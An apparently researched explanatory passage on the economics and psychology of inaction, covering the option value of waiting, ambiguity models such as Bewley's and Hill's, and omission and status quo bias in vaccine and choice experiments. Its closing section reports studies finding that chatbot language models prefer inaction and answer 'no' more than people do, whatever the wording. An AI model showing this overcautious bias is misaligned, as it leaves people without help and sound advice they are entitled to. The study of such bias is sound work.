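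| Wait, and build only if the price rises | $1,545 | $0 | $773 |

Waiting costs the firm about $55 if the price rises and saves it $400 if the price falls. If the firm simply invests whenever the average profit is positive, it should build at any current price above about $145. When it can wait, it should build now only if the price is above $249, assuming the price will still rise or fall by half.

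If the price could rise to $500 instead of $300, the average profit from building now would jump to $1,600. But the average profit from waiting would rise by the same amount, so the firm should still wait. Siddiqui calls this the "bad news principle" and attributes it to the economist Ben Bernanke: only the size of the possible fall affects the price at which the firm should stop waiting.

Waiting is the better choice only if the factory is hard to resell. If the firm could sell it next year for the full $1,600, it could build now and sell if the price fell, for an average profit of $827, which is more than it would get by waiting. The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

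The argument also doesn't always favour doing nothing, because the extra value belongs to whichever option keeps more choices open. A government that postpones pollution controls while it studies a lake may lose the lake, but if it imposes the controls now, it can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

Economists disagree about how to define this value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the environmental and business definitions are equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that they can differ. In one of his examples, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to return 4 or nothing, so starting it now is worth 1 on average. A firm that waits learns the return before investing, so it gains 3 in the good case and loses nothing in the bad one. If a gain next year is worth 0.9 times the same gain today,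 waiting is worth 1.35 on average.

The business version of the option value is 0.35, the gain from waiting instead of starting now. The environmental version is 0.45, the gain from learning for a firm that has already decided to wait. Both lead to the same decision if used correctly. But someone who compares the environmental figure with the project's value of 1 will wrongly conclude that the firm should start now, because that leaves out the 0.9 the project would be worth if the firm did it a year later without learning anything.

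Some evidence suggests that firms consider the value of waiting. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* reports that the size and timing of Canadian copper mines' investments fit the theory well, and that a statistical test rejects the simple rule based on average profit. However, an industry could fit the theory and still wait too long in particular cases.

### When waiting doesn't pay

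Traeger's example also shows how impatience can outweigh the benefit of learning. Waiting is worth 1.5 times what a gain of 1 next year is worth today, so if that gain is worth less than two-thirds today, the firm should start now. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that a firm should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

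The information also has to arrive while the agent can still use it. Suppose the forager puts the chance that a berry is edible at 0.9, and a neighbour who can always tell will advise her for free when he gets home. Birds may strip the bush before then. Eating now is worth 5, while waiting is worth 9 if the berries survive and nothing if they don't. She should wait only if the chance that they survive is above 5/9, or about 56%.

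In other cases no amount of waiting will produce the information. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which a firm can observe without starting a project, from technical uncertainty about how much work the project will take. He notes that a firm can resolve technical uncertainty only by going ahead with the project. Suppose a tunnel will be worth 1,000, and the first stage of digging costs 100 and reveals whether the rest will cost 500 or 1,500, with equal probability. The average total cost is 1,100, so a firm that commits to the whole tunnel loses 100 on average. A firm that digs the first stage and stops on bad news makes an average profit of 150. If it waited for better information before digging, it would never get it, and agents that learn only by acting face the same problem with every choice.

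Even when waiting brings information, a greater loss from delay lowers the threshold for acting. Suppose a wrong repair means a loss of 1 for the mechanic, and she must eventually repair something. The best point to stop is the lead that gives her the lowest average total loss.

| Cost of each reading | Best lead | Probability of being right | Average number of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 | 0.996 | 24 |
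| 0.005 | 5 | 0.97 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.94 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.80 | 4 |

In medicine, the harm done by waiting can change from day to day. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, on an infection of the membranes around the brain, notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, and that the treatment threshold shifts as the patient gets better or worse. If the patient gets worse while the doctor is waiting for a test result, it may become right to start treatment without it.

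A deadline lowers the threshold even if every reading costs the same. Suppose readings cost the mechanic 0.01 each, so that with unlimited time she would wait for a lead of four. If she has only one reading left and one cause is already ahead by one, that reading can at most produce a tie, which would give her no reason to switch. She should therefore make the repair now, even though the probability that she has the right cause is only 0.67. With two readings left she should stop at a lead of two, and with three left, at a lead of three. As the deadline approaches, her threshold falls from 0.94 to 0.89, then 0.80, then 0.67.

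Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines*, found the same pattern when the agent doesn't know exactly when its time will run out. For a large class of such deadlines, the best policy is to gather evidence until it reaches a threshold that falls steadily over time. People seem to lower their thresholds too. Bhui (2019) tested the theory on decisions in which the evidence was related to the values of the options, and found that falling thresholds matched most participants' behaviour better than constant ones. A constant threshold already accounted well for participants' mean response times and accuracy, so the difference doesn't show up in those averages.

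## The view that thin evidence leaves beliefs too uncertain to act on

Once the newcomer has seen four people eat a berry without harm, and has no way to learn more, both the threshold formula and the argument for waiting imply that she should eat one. Some economists and philosophers think she may reasonably leave the berry anyway. In their view, four berries are too few to support a figure as exact as 0.83, and she shouldn't have to treat it like the local's 0.83, which rests on a thousand berries.

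In *Cautiousness*, Compte and Postlewaite (2012) describe a man called Tom who has worked out the probabilities for an unfamiliar decision as well as he can. He could have reached the same figures, and so the same expected values, with far more information, but he feels he should be more cautious when he knows less. One reply is that Tom should assign probabilities to the different figures he might have used and then average them, as the northern forager did when she allowed for her rule failing. Compte and Postlewaite answer that Tom has no reason to trust these new probabilities more than the old ones, and probably has reason to trust them less.

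An agent's choice can depend entirely on the exact probabilities the agent assigns. The northern forager left the berry when she gave her rule a 60% chance of holding, but ate it when she gave the rule 70%. If nothing she has seen favours one figure over the other, her decision depends on an arbitrary number.

### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. Brian Hill's *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018) uses a version with two urns that contain only black and white balls. You have seen a million draws from one urn, half of them black, and you know nothing about the other except its possible colours. Many people would rather bet on the sampled urn, whichever colour they have to bet on.

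No single probability explains why someone would prefer the sampled urn both for a bet on black and for a bet on white. They would have to think that each colour has less than an even chance in the unsampled urn. But one of the two colours has to come up, so their chances must add up to 1 and can't both be less than half.

An expected-utility theorist can call the preference a mistake, but Hill thinks it is reasonable and gives a medical case. A doctor puts the chance that each of two patients has a certain disease at 2/3. All the tests support that figure for one patient, while for the other the tests conflict and 2/3 is only a best guess. Expected-utility theory requires the doctor to recommend the same invasive treatment to both, but many people would want the doctor to be more cautious with the second. Some of that intuition may come from the hope that another test would settle the matter,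 and expected-utility theory already accepts that as a reason to wait. The case therefore supports Hill only if people still have the intuition when no further test is possible.

Those who share Hill's intuition usually represent the doctor's beliefs with a set of priors, which are several probability distributions she holds at once because the evidence doesn't single one out. Suppose an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black balls and at least 20 white ones. The chance of drawing black could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. Hill describes someone who would pay at most $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, and would sell the same bet for no less than $800,000. An agent with a single probability has one price at which she would either buy or sell, but Hill sees no reason why rationality should require such a price.

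### Bewley's unanimity rule and inertia

The economist Truman Bewley used sets of priors to explain inaction in a discussion paper of 1986, which a journal published 16 years later. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops the assumption of completeness, according to which a rational agent can compare any two options. From the other standard axioms he derives a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent prefers option x to option y only if

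expected value of x > expected value of y, under every prior in the set.

If the set contains a single prior, this is expected-utility theory. The wider the set, the more pairs of options the agent can't compare.

Suppose the forager's priors for the berry being edible cover every probability from 0.6 to 0.95. With c = 0, eating is worth 50p − 40, which runs from −10 to 7.5, while leaving the berry is worth 0. Eating is better under some of her priors and worse under others, so she prefers neither. She would prefer to eat only if her lowest probability were above the threshold of 0.8, and prefer to leave the berry only if her highest were below it. If the berry were slightly tastier, with G = 11, the value of eating would run from −9.4 to 8.45, and she would still be undecided.

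The forager's lack of a preference doesn't determine what she does, so Bewley adds an inertia assumption, that an agent stays with the status quo unless she prefers an alternative. If the forager doesn't normally eat these berries, she will leave this one. Bewley says that inertia is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it, and that an agent would be equally rational to choose an option she can't compare with the status quo. His theory therefore allows the forager to leave the berry but doesn't require it.

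Inertia protects an agent from one kind of exploitation. If she chose at random between options she couldn't compare, she might swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A minus a small fee, and lose a little on each round. If she moves only when every prior favours the move, each swap improves her position under all of them, so she can't end up paying to return to where she started. The philosopher Adam Elga raises a different objection, that such agents can turn down a series of bets that together guarantee a gain.

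The assumption is easiest to defend when a new option comes as a surprise. Bewley gives an example of what can go wrong when the option could have been foreseen. A woman borrows against an uncertain future income, and an insurer may later offer her cover against a bad year. If she ignores this possibility when deciding how much to borrow, she may have no reason to buy the insurance when it is offered. But borrowing slightly more and planning to buy some insurance if she could would have been better under every one of her priors, however unlikely the offer was. Bewley answers that nobody can plan for everything, and that a sensible person with an incomplete plan might change it only when she sees a clear improvement. He admits that this makes it much less clear what counts as rational.

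The theory is appealing partly because it explains why people often disagree but rarely bet outside casinos and racetracks. If one farmer puts the chance of a good harvest at 0.4 and another at 0.6, both expect to gain from a bet at even odds. But if the first farmer's probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.55 and the second's from 0.45 to 0.7, the ranges overlap. No odds then give both farmers an expected gain under every probability in their ranges, so they don't bet. Bewley thought the same reasoning might explain missing insurance markets and rigid wages, but he warned that explaining such facts doesn't show that people really decide this way.

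### Judging each option by its worst prior

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule for sets of priors, known as maxmin expected utility. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under the prior that is worst for that option, then chooses the option with the highest minimum. Some designers of "pessimistic" AI agents have adapted this rule.

The rule explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's example. If you think the chance of black in the unsampled urn lies between 1/4 and 3/4, a bet on either colour that pays $100 is worth $25 at worst, while the same bet on the sampled urn is worth $50. Bewley's theory leaves these choices open, and he says that Ellsberg's results neither confirm nor contradict it.

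Under both rules, the forager leaves an unfamiliar berry, since eating it is worth −10 under her most pessimistic prior and leaving it is worth 0. The rules differ if she is already eating. Suppose she has these berries every morning, and a rumour of poisoning has just widened her range for the chance that they are safe to 0.6 to 0.95. A maxmin agent stops, because she chooses the option with the better worst case, whatever her habits. Bewley's agent goes on eating, because she changes what she does only if the alternative is better under every prior, and under her most hopeful one she would lose 7.5 by stopping.

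Maxmin and Bewley's rule differ in the same way on insurance. A homeowner thinks the chance of a flood this year is between 1% and 5%. A flood would cost him 100, and a policy costs 3. Without the policy his expected loss is 5 under the worst prior, so a maxmin agent buys it. Bewley's agent doesn't, because at 1% his expected loss is only 1. But if he already had the policy he would renew it, because at 5% dropping it would save him 3 and add 5 to his expected loss.

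Some experimental evidence favours Bewley on this point. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, reports a study by Roca and colleagues (2006), who gave people one of the options in an Ellsberg-style experiment and asked whether they wanted to exchange it for another. People tended to keep what they had even when its probabilities were unknown and those of the alternative were known, whereas a maxmin agent would have exchanged it.

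However, Ortoleva's result makes this evidence harder to interpret. Bewley assumes that an agent can't compare some options and concludes that she will often stay put. Ortoleva instead assumes a bias towards the status quo: if an agent likes an option at least as much as another when it isn't the status quo, she strictly prefers it when it is. Together with fairly standard axioms, this implies that she will leave the status quo only if every prior in some set favours leaving. An agent who is merely attached to what she has can therefore behave exactly like one whose evidence is too thin to support a single probability, and Roca's participants could have been either kind.

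### Hill's link between confidence and stakes

An agent with a fixed set of priors is as cautious about trivial choices as about important ones. If a maxmin agent thinks the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, a bet on black is worth nothing to her whether the prize is $1 or $1 billion. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposed that the more an agent has to gain or lose, the more confident she should be in a belief before relying on it.

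Hill replaces the single set of priors with a confidence ranking, a series of sets in which each contains the one before. An agent holds a belief at a given level of confidence if the belief holds under every prior in the set for that level. Hill compares the sets to groups within a scientific community. The smallest group contains only the leading scientists, the next adds all the professors, and a larger one adds every active researcher. As the group grows, its members agree on fewer things, but what they agree on deserves more confidence.

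The other part of the model is a rule that assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. Hill calls this rule the cautiousness coefficient. It represents an agent's attitude to choosing without much confidence, so two people with the same beliefs can have different coefficients. The agent can then apply either Bewley's unanimity rule or maxmin to the set.

Suppose the forager's probabilities range from 0.82 to 0.90 when the stakes are low and from 0.6 to 0.95 when they are high. She first finds the usual berry, then one with every payoff ten times as large.

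| Payoffs | Threshold | Range she uses | Value of eating | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 10, loss 40 | 0.8 | 0.82 to 0.90 | 1 to 5 | Eats |
| Gain 100, loss 400 | 0.8 | 0.60 to 0.95 | −100 to 75 | Keeps to the status quo |

An expected-utility maximiser who puts the probability at 0.86 eats both times, since eating is worth 3 in one case and 30 in the other. Hill's agent has the same threshold in both cases, but with the larger payoffs she can no longer rely on the belief that the probability is above it. Under the unanimity rule, higher stakes can leave her undecided about a berry she would otherwise have eaten, but they can't make her prefer to refuse it, because the wider set of priors still includes all those that favoured eating.

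Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, gives an example with an urn. You have seen 15 draws, 9 of them black. One bet pays $15 if the next ball is black and costs you $10 if it is white, so it is worth taking if the chance of black is above 0.4. Another has the same odds but pays $1.5 million or costs you $1 million. Hill thinks you could reasonably accept the small bet and be undecided about the large one, even if you value each dollar equally. He supports this with a statistical test. If only 40% of the balls were black, you would see nine or more black balls in 15 draws about 9.5% of the time. You can therefore reject the 40% hypothesis at the 10% level but not at the stricter 5% level, and Hill argues that larger bets should have to pass stricter tests.

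A drawback of the proposal is that an agent's choices can depend on whether she is offered bets separately or together. Hill describes a person who would spend $10 on a particular bet whatever she already owns, but who is undecided about spending $10,000 on a thousand such bets. He thinks this is reasonable and weakens the usual axioms to allow it. But if someone offers her the $10 bet a thousand times before any of the bets pays out, she will end up with the $10,000 gamble she wouldn't have taken all at once, which means that either buying the small bets or doubting the large one was a mistake.

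Hill also leaves open how to measure the stakes. His suggestions include the worst possible outcome and the largest difference between the two options in any one state of the world. Suppose the forager receives a gift that improves every outcome by 1,000. The worst outcome is now much less bad, so by the first measure the stakes are lower, and she may use a narrower range and eat the berry with the larger payoffs. But the gift doesn't change the differences between eating and refusing, so by the second measure she remains undecided.

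If an agent has no status quo option and must choose, Hill says she can either respect the level of confidence that the stakes require and add a further rule, such as maxmin, or "go on hunches" and use the smallest set of probabilities. With the larger payoffs, a forager who respects confidence refuses the berry, because eating it has an expected value of −100 at worst. A forager who goes on hunches eats it, because even at a probability of 0.82 the expected value is 10.

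An agent who considers a wider range of probabilities when the stakes are higher can make circular choices. In Hill's example, option A pays 500 for certain, option B pays 4,100 if some event happens and loses 2,000 if it doesn't, and option C pays 1,000 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The agent measures the stakes by the worst possible outcome, so she uses probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8 for the event whenever B is available, and exactly 0.6 otherwise. She values each option by its lowest expected payoff across the probabilities she uses. She therefore chooses A over B (500 against 440), B over C (440 against 400) and C over A (600 against 500). Hill shows that she can avoid such circles by assigning stakes to each option separately instead of to each pair. In this example, C is then worth 600, A 500 and B 440, whatever she compares them with.

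### When a rival theory beats the status quo

People often keep to the status quo without considering the alternatives at all. Gilboa and Wang (2019), in *Rational status quo*, ask when this behaviour is consistent with sensible learning. One of their examples is Mary, who gets up and goes to work without asking herself whether to quit. She behaves as if she held the theory that her current choice is the best one, along with several rival theories that favour other choices. Each theory assigns a probability to every kind of evidence she might see. She stays with the status quo as long as

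probability of the evidence under the status quo theory ≥ d × its probability under the rival,

for every rival theory. The number d is at most 1 and can differ between rivals. When it is below 1, the status quo theory has a head start.

Suppose the forager has always walked past a certain bush. Her status quo theory is that half its berries are edible, and the rival theory is that 90% are. With no evidence the two theories tie, and she keeps walking. Each observation of someone eating a berry safely is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, times as probable under the rival theory. If d is 1, one such observation is enough to change her behaviour. If d is 0.1, the rival theory must make her evidence more than ten times as probable, which takes four such observations.

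The head start lets weak evidence add up. When d is 1 for every rival, only the proportions of different kinds of evidence matter, so if one case doesn't change the agent's mind, ten of the same kind won't either. Gilboa and Wang find this too restrictive. If d is below 1, someone can dismiss a single hate crime against her ethnic group as an aberration but decide to emigrate after ten. In both versions, once some kind of evidence has made the agent leave the status quo, more of the same can't bring her back. An economist who finds people going back could therefore conclude that they aren't following the model. They might still be rational, because evidence can change its meaning as it accumulates. In Gilboa and Wang's example, a pop star's endorsement of a product attracts customers at first but looks suspicious after too many advertisements.

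This account needs no set of priors. An agent with ordinary probabilities would behave the same way if she were rewarded only for picking the right theory and d were the rival theory's prior probability divided by that of the status quo theory. The account therefore gives less support than Bewley's theory does to the idea that thin evidence calls for special caution. The formula also leaves out how much harm error or inaction would do. A starving forager would walk past the bush for as long as a well-fed one, unless her hunger changed the value of d.

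### What happens as evidence accumulates

To compare the accounts, suppose each of the forager's priors has the same effect as having already seen some number of berries. The newcomer's single prior counts as one edible berry and one poisonous berry. A set of priors might include every mixture worth up to two berries, from all edible to all poisonous. After n safe meals, the lowest probability in that set that the next berry is edible is n/(n + 2), which first exceeds 0.8 after the ninth meal. For Hill's agent, suppose this set applies at low stakes and a set worth up to 20 berries applies when all the payoffs are ten times as large.

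The table uses c = 0, the unanimity version of Hill's rule with inertia, and d = 0.1 for Gilboa and Wang. The forager starts with no evidence and then sees only safe meals or only poisonings.

| Account | Safe meals before she starts eating | Poisonings before she stops eating |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior | 4 | 0 |
| Maxmin | 9 | 0 |
| Bewley | 9 | 1 |
| Hill, low stakes | 9 | 1 |
| Hill, payoffs ten times as large | 81 | 6 |
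| Gilboa and Wang | 4 | 2 |

On Hill's account, a growing record of safe meals justifies small risks long before it justifies large ones. But higher stakes also make the agent slower to give up a dangerous habit. With the larger payoffs, a forager who already eats the berries would continue after seeing five people poisoned, because her most hopeful prior still puts the chance of an edible berry at 0.8. If she used the maxmin version of Hill's rule, she would stop before anyone fell ill.

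Enough evidence usually ends the indecision. After seeing a thousand berries, half of them edible, a forager with the smaller set of priors has probabilities between 0.499 and 0.501, and not eating is the better choice under every prior. How soon this happens depends on which priors she admits. If some of them carry as much weight as seeing 100 poisonous berries, she must see 401 safe meals before she starts eating. If she sets no limit on that weight, no number of safe meals will be enough. Bewley treats the width of the set as a measure of how uncertain the agent is, but his theory doesn't determine how wide it should be for someone who has seen four berries.

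## The view that the preference for inaction is often a mistake

The consequences of error, the prospect of learning more and distrust of a probability estimate can each justify inaction. Many psychologists think people also hold back when none of these reasons applies. Omission bias is a tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current one. Choice deferral means putting off a decision, which is a mistake when the delay brings nothing useful.

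People who do nothing may care about something the observer has left out, so their inaction alone can't show that they are wrong. The best experiments therefore keep the consequences the same and change something that shouldn't affect the choice.

### Refusing a vaccine that saves lives

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease, but its side effects kill some children. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects at which they thought the government should make the vaccine compulsory. The vaccine saves lives on balance at any rate below 10 in 10,000, so someone who cares only about the number of deaths should accept 9. Only 9% of the students answered 9 or 10. Another 57% answered between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine.

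The researchers then asked the students to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the disease. The death totals were the same as before, but 47% of the students now accepted the maximum rate. Some students had objected to compulsory vaccination itself, but that objection applies equally to both versions, so it doesn't explain the change.

In a second experiment, 28 students decided whether to vaccinate their own imaginary one-year-old. The disease again killed 10 in 10,000. The table shows the average death rate they would accept among vaccinated children, excluding four students who had misunderstood the task.

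| What the students were told | Deaths accepted per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The vaccine has fatal side effects | 5.46 |
| Only 1% of children are susceptible to dying from the disease | 5.46 |
| Only 1% of children are susceptible to the side effects | 4.35 |
| A body chemical makes 1% of children susceptible to the side effects | 3.21 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails | 7.13 |

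A parent who accepts at most 5 deaths from the vaccine to prevent 10 from the disease treats a death from the vaccine as twice as bad. The students were even more reluctant when they heard that some children were susceptible to the side effects, although nobody could find out which ones and the overall death rates hadn't changed.

This comes close to directly testing whether scarce information justifies their caution. The students knew the overall probabilities exactly, so they had no reason to replace them with a range. To rule out learning more, Ritov and Baron told another 22 students that a test for susceptibility existed but worked only at birth, and that it had not been available when their child was born. Eight were less willing to vaccinate than in the basic version and one was more willing. Hearing that only some children were susceptible to the disease had no clear effect. The students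 seem to have worried about missing information only when it concerned the results of acting.

Ritov and Baron tested 40 more students and found no sign that their reluctance came from assuming the worst, namely that their own child was susceptible. That assumption should have made them more reluctant as the side effects became more dangerous for susceptible children.

### Keeping what one has and putting off the choice

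In their 1988 experiments, Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle. They could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Other students read that much of the money was already in one of these, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Students chose an option more often when it was the current one. From their results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that a candidate who would get half the votes in a race without an incumbent would get 59% as the incumbent.

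A student who knew little about investing could reasonably treat the great-uncle's choice as evidence that it was a good one. In another question, students also leaned towards whichever colour of new car the researchers had presented as the status quo, and that preference is harder to justify in the same way.

A survey of electricity customers in California found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their own service, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one. Some of these customers may have adapted to their service, for instance by buying a generator, so some of this preference may not be a bias.

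Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, asked students to imagine that they were thinking of buying a CD player and came across a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony for $99, 66% would buy it and 34% would wait to learn more. When the shop also offered a top-quality Aiwa for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% would wait. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa at $105, only 24% would wait. Conflict between two good options seems to have caused the delay, since adding a bad option didn't increase it.

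A shopper with settled preferences who would rather buy the Sony than wait has no reason to wait just because a second player is also on sale. But a shopper might take two bargains as a sign that other shops have bargains too, and then waiting makes more sense. The vaccine experiments are stronger evidence of a mistake because they leave less room for such explanations.

### How well the findings hold up

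*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021) combined the results of 21 samples from 13 articles. On average, people favoured omissions over equivalent acts by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. There were also some signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones. This omission bias therefore looks real, but its size is uncertain, and the evidence for it is weaker in decisions than in judgements of blame.

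Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenged the vaccine results in particular. Most of their participants were willing to vaccinate despite the risk of side effects, and said they would regret not doing so. Connolly and Reb thought the earlier studies had confused people by asking them to fill in a number, which also invites extreme answers.

Ritov and Baron's experiment with 40 students shows how much the preference for inaction could matter. When the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000 children, the students would vaccinate, on average, only if the disease killed more than 2,584. A few very high answers can produce an average like that, and the effect was much milder in the experiment with 28 students, who ticked the death rates they would accept. The smaller estimate is therefore safer to rely on.

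It is also unclear how many people have the bias. Ritov and Baron write that most participants in their studies did not show it, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% who accepted fewer than 9 deaths in the first experiment. The bias also does not seem to be universal. In *Mayan morality*, Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) found that people in a rural Mayan community did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions.

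### Why people might prefer not to act

Regret is one proposed cause of the preference for inaction. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found that people tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the decision-maker would later learn the outcome. Learning the outcome later changes neither the risk nor the information available when deciding, so scarce evidence can't explain the difference, though an agent who counts regret as a harm in itself might still be consistent.

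People may also feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. One participant in the 1990 study wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine." This fits the last row of the table, where students accepted more deaths if the vaccine failed and the disease caused them. Ritov and Baron think people are extending a good rule too far. Harmful acts usually involve worse intentions and more knowledge than harmful omissions, but here the parent knows the consequences of both choices.

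Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose an edible berry is worth 10 to the forager, a poisonous one harms her by 10, and hunger does her no harm. Her threshold is 0.5. If she counts losses double, it rises to 20/30, or about 0.67. But if the berry is already in her bowl and she thinks of it as hers, leaving it also feels like a loss, and her threshold falls back to 0.5. The consequences are the same in both cases, so this change in her threshold is hard to defend.

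Loss aversion cannot explain the preference for a particular car colour, since neither colour is a loss. The psychologists David Gal and Derek Rucker argue that much of the evidence for loss aversion really shows inertia, a tendency to leave things as they are. Inertia may come from the effort of switching or from having no clear preference, and Bewley's theory treats it as consistent with rationality in the latter case. A researcher can test whether someone's inaction comes from lacking a clear preference by giving them a precise probability and clear consequences, then changing only which outcome follows from doing nothing. People whose evidence was too thin to support a preference should now choose the same outcome either way, while those who simply avoid acting will still choose whichever outcome needs no action.

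### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to check a preference for inaction without an experiment. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, should explain why the current level is better than those on either side. Few of the possible levels can be better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the current level were one of them.

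Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people oppose a safe treatment that would raise it, and nearly everyone would oppose lowering it. They then imagine a poison in the water that would make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy that exactly cancels its effect. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poison unless somebody intervenes. A person who wouldn't intervene has trouble explaining why raising intelligence was wrong.

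The reversal test puts the burden of proof on those who defend the status quo, but they can sometimes meet it. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may have already brought a trait to a good level, that changing it may take a lot of money or effort, or that the change may carry unknown risks. The test also applies only to things that can be increased or decreased, which excludes many choices, such as whether to accept a job.

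When evidence is scarce, it can be sensible to reject both an increase and a decrease. Suppose a doctor's patient takes 50 mg of a drug, and she thinks the best dose is equally likely to be 40 mg or 60 mg. A 10 mg change brings a benefit of 5 in the right direction and a harm of 5 in the wrong one, and either change adds a burden of 1 in extra monitoring. Each change therefore has an expected value of −1. Unless she can learn more or try a new dose briefly, she should keep the dose at 50 mg, even though she is certain that it isn't the best one. The reversal test would reveal a bias only if she could not give a reason of this kind.

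### Cheap errors and blame

Biologists and psychologists have argued that some apparent biases are useful. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, defend error management theory, according to which natural selection favours a bias towards the less harmful error when people must decide under uncertainty and one error has reliably done more harm. Leaning towards inaction is useful when the probability that acting will turn out well is below the threshold set by how much harm a mistaken action and inaction would each do. A well-fed forager is therefore right to leave berries that have a 75% chance of being edible, though she would seem biased to a psychologist who counted her mistakes without considering how much harm each did.

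However, the same condition can favour action. Jumping away from a stick that looks like a snake does little harm, while ignoring a real snake may be fatal. In the vaccine experiments, either error results in a child's death, so wrongly vaccinating is no worse than wrongly withholding the vaccine. The theory could explain why people habitually avoid harmful acts, but it doesn't show that the habit leads to the right choice in these experiments.

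Blame gives the decision-maker a more immediate reason to prefer inaction. Suppose that treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one each do 10 units of harm, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 0.5. If the doctor will lose another 30 units in damages or reputation for treating a healthy patient, and nothing for failing to treat a sick one, her own threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. Her caution is rational for her, but patients whose probability of disease lies between 0.5 and 0.8 miss treatment that would help them on average. The remedy is to change what she is liable for rather than how she reasons.

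Ritov and Baron give the case of a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus that caused a permanent neurological injury in 1 dose out of 310,000, far less harm than whooping cough alone had once done to infants. Manufacturers were liable for injuries from the vaccine but not for deciding to stop making it. In 1987 the only American manufacturer set aside 70% of the price to cover legal claims. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, accordingly describe choosing omissions as a strategy rather than a bias.

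Liability can't be the whole explanation, because people show the same preference when nobody else could blame them. Spranca, Minsk and Baron asked participants to choose between a treatment with a 15% chance of causing death and a disease with a 20% chance. In 13% of cases, they refused the treatment and said they didn't want to be responsible for deaths. This happened as often when they imagined being the patient as when they imagined being a doctor or a health official. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, only 2% preferred the treatment.

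### When people prefer to act

Action bias is the opposite tendency, to act when doing nothing would be better. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli et al., 2007) examined 286 penalty kicks. The goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 6% of the kicks, although 29% of the shots went there. They saved about a third of the shots when they stayed and about 13% when they jumped. The first figure is based on only 18 kicks, and kickers would aim at the corners more often if goalkeepers stopped jumping, so the best strategy is less clear than these percentages suggest.

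The researchers suggest that letting in a goal while standing still feels worse because goalkeepers normally jump. If this is right, people avoid whichever choice would be harder to excuse, and that is sometimes inaction. Ritov and Baron's 1995 study also found that people thought it better to change a production process than to leave it alone when they didn't know the outcome. Earlier work by Ritov, Baron and Hodes found that people in a position of responsibility tended to favour acting. Telling everyone to lower their thresholds for acting would therefore make some of these mistakes worse.

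### Omission bias in language models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with 285 people from a representative American sample. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Both groups answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

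404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The language models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between opposite wordings, while the four models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Scarce information can't justify this, because both wordings describe the same choice with the same facts.

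Cheung and colleagues suspect that the cause is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without fine-tuning had neither. Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, also had neither. The evidence comes from one family of models and doesn't show which part of the chatbot training is responsible.

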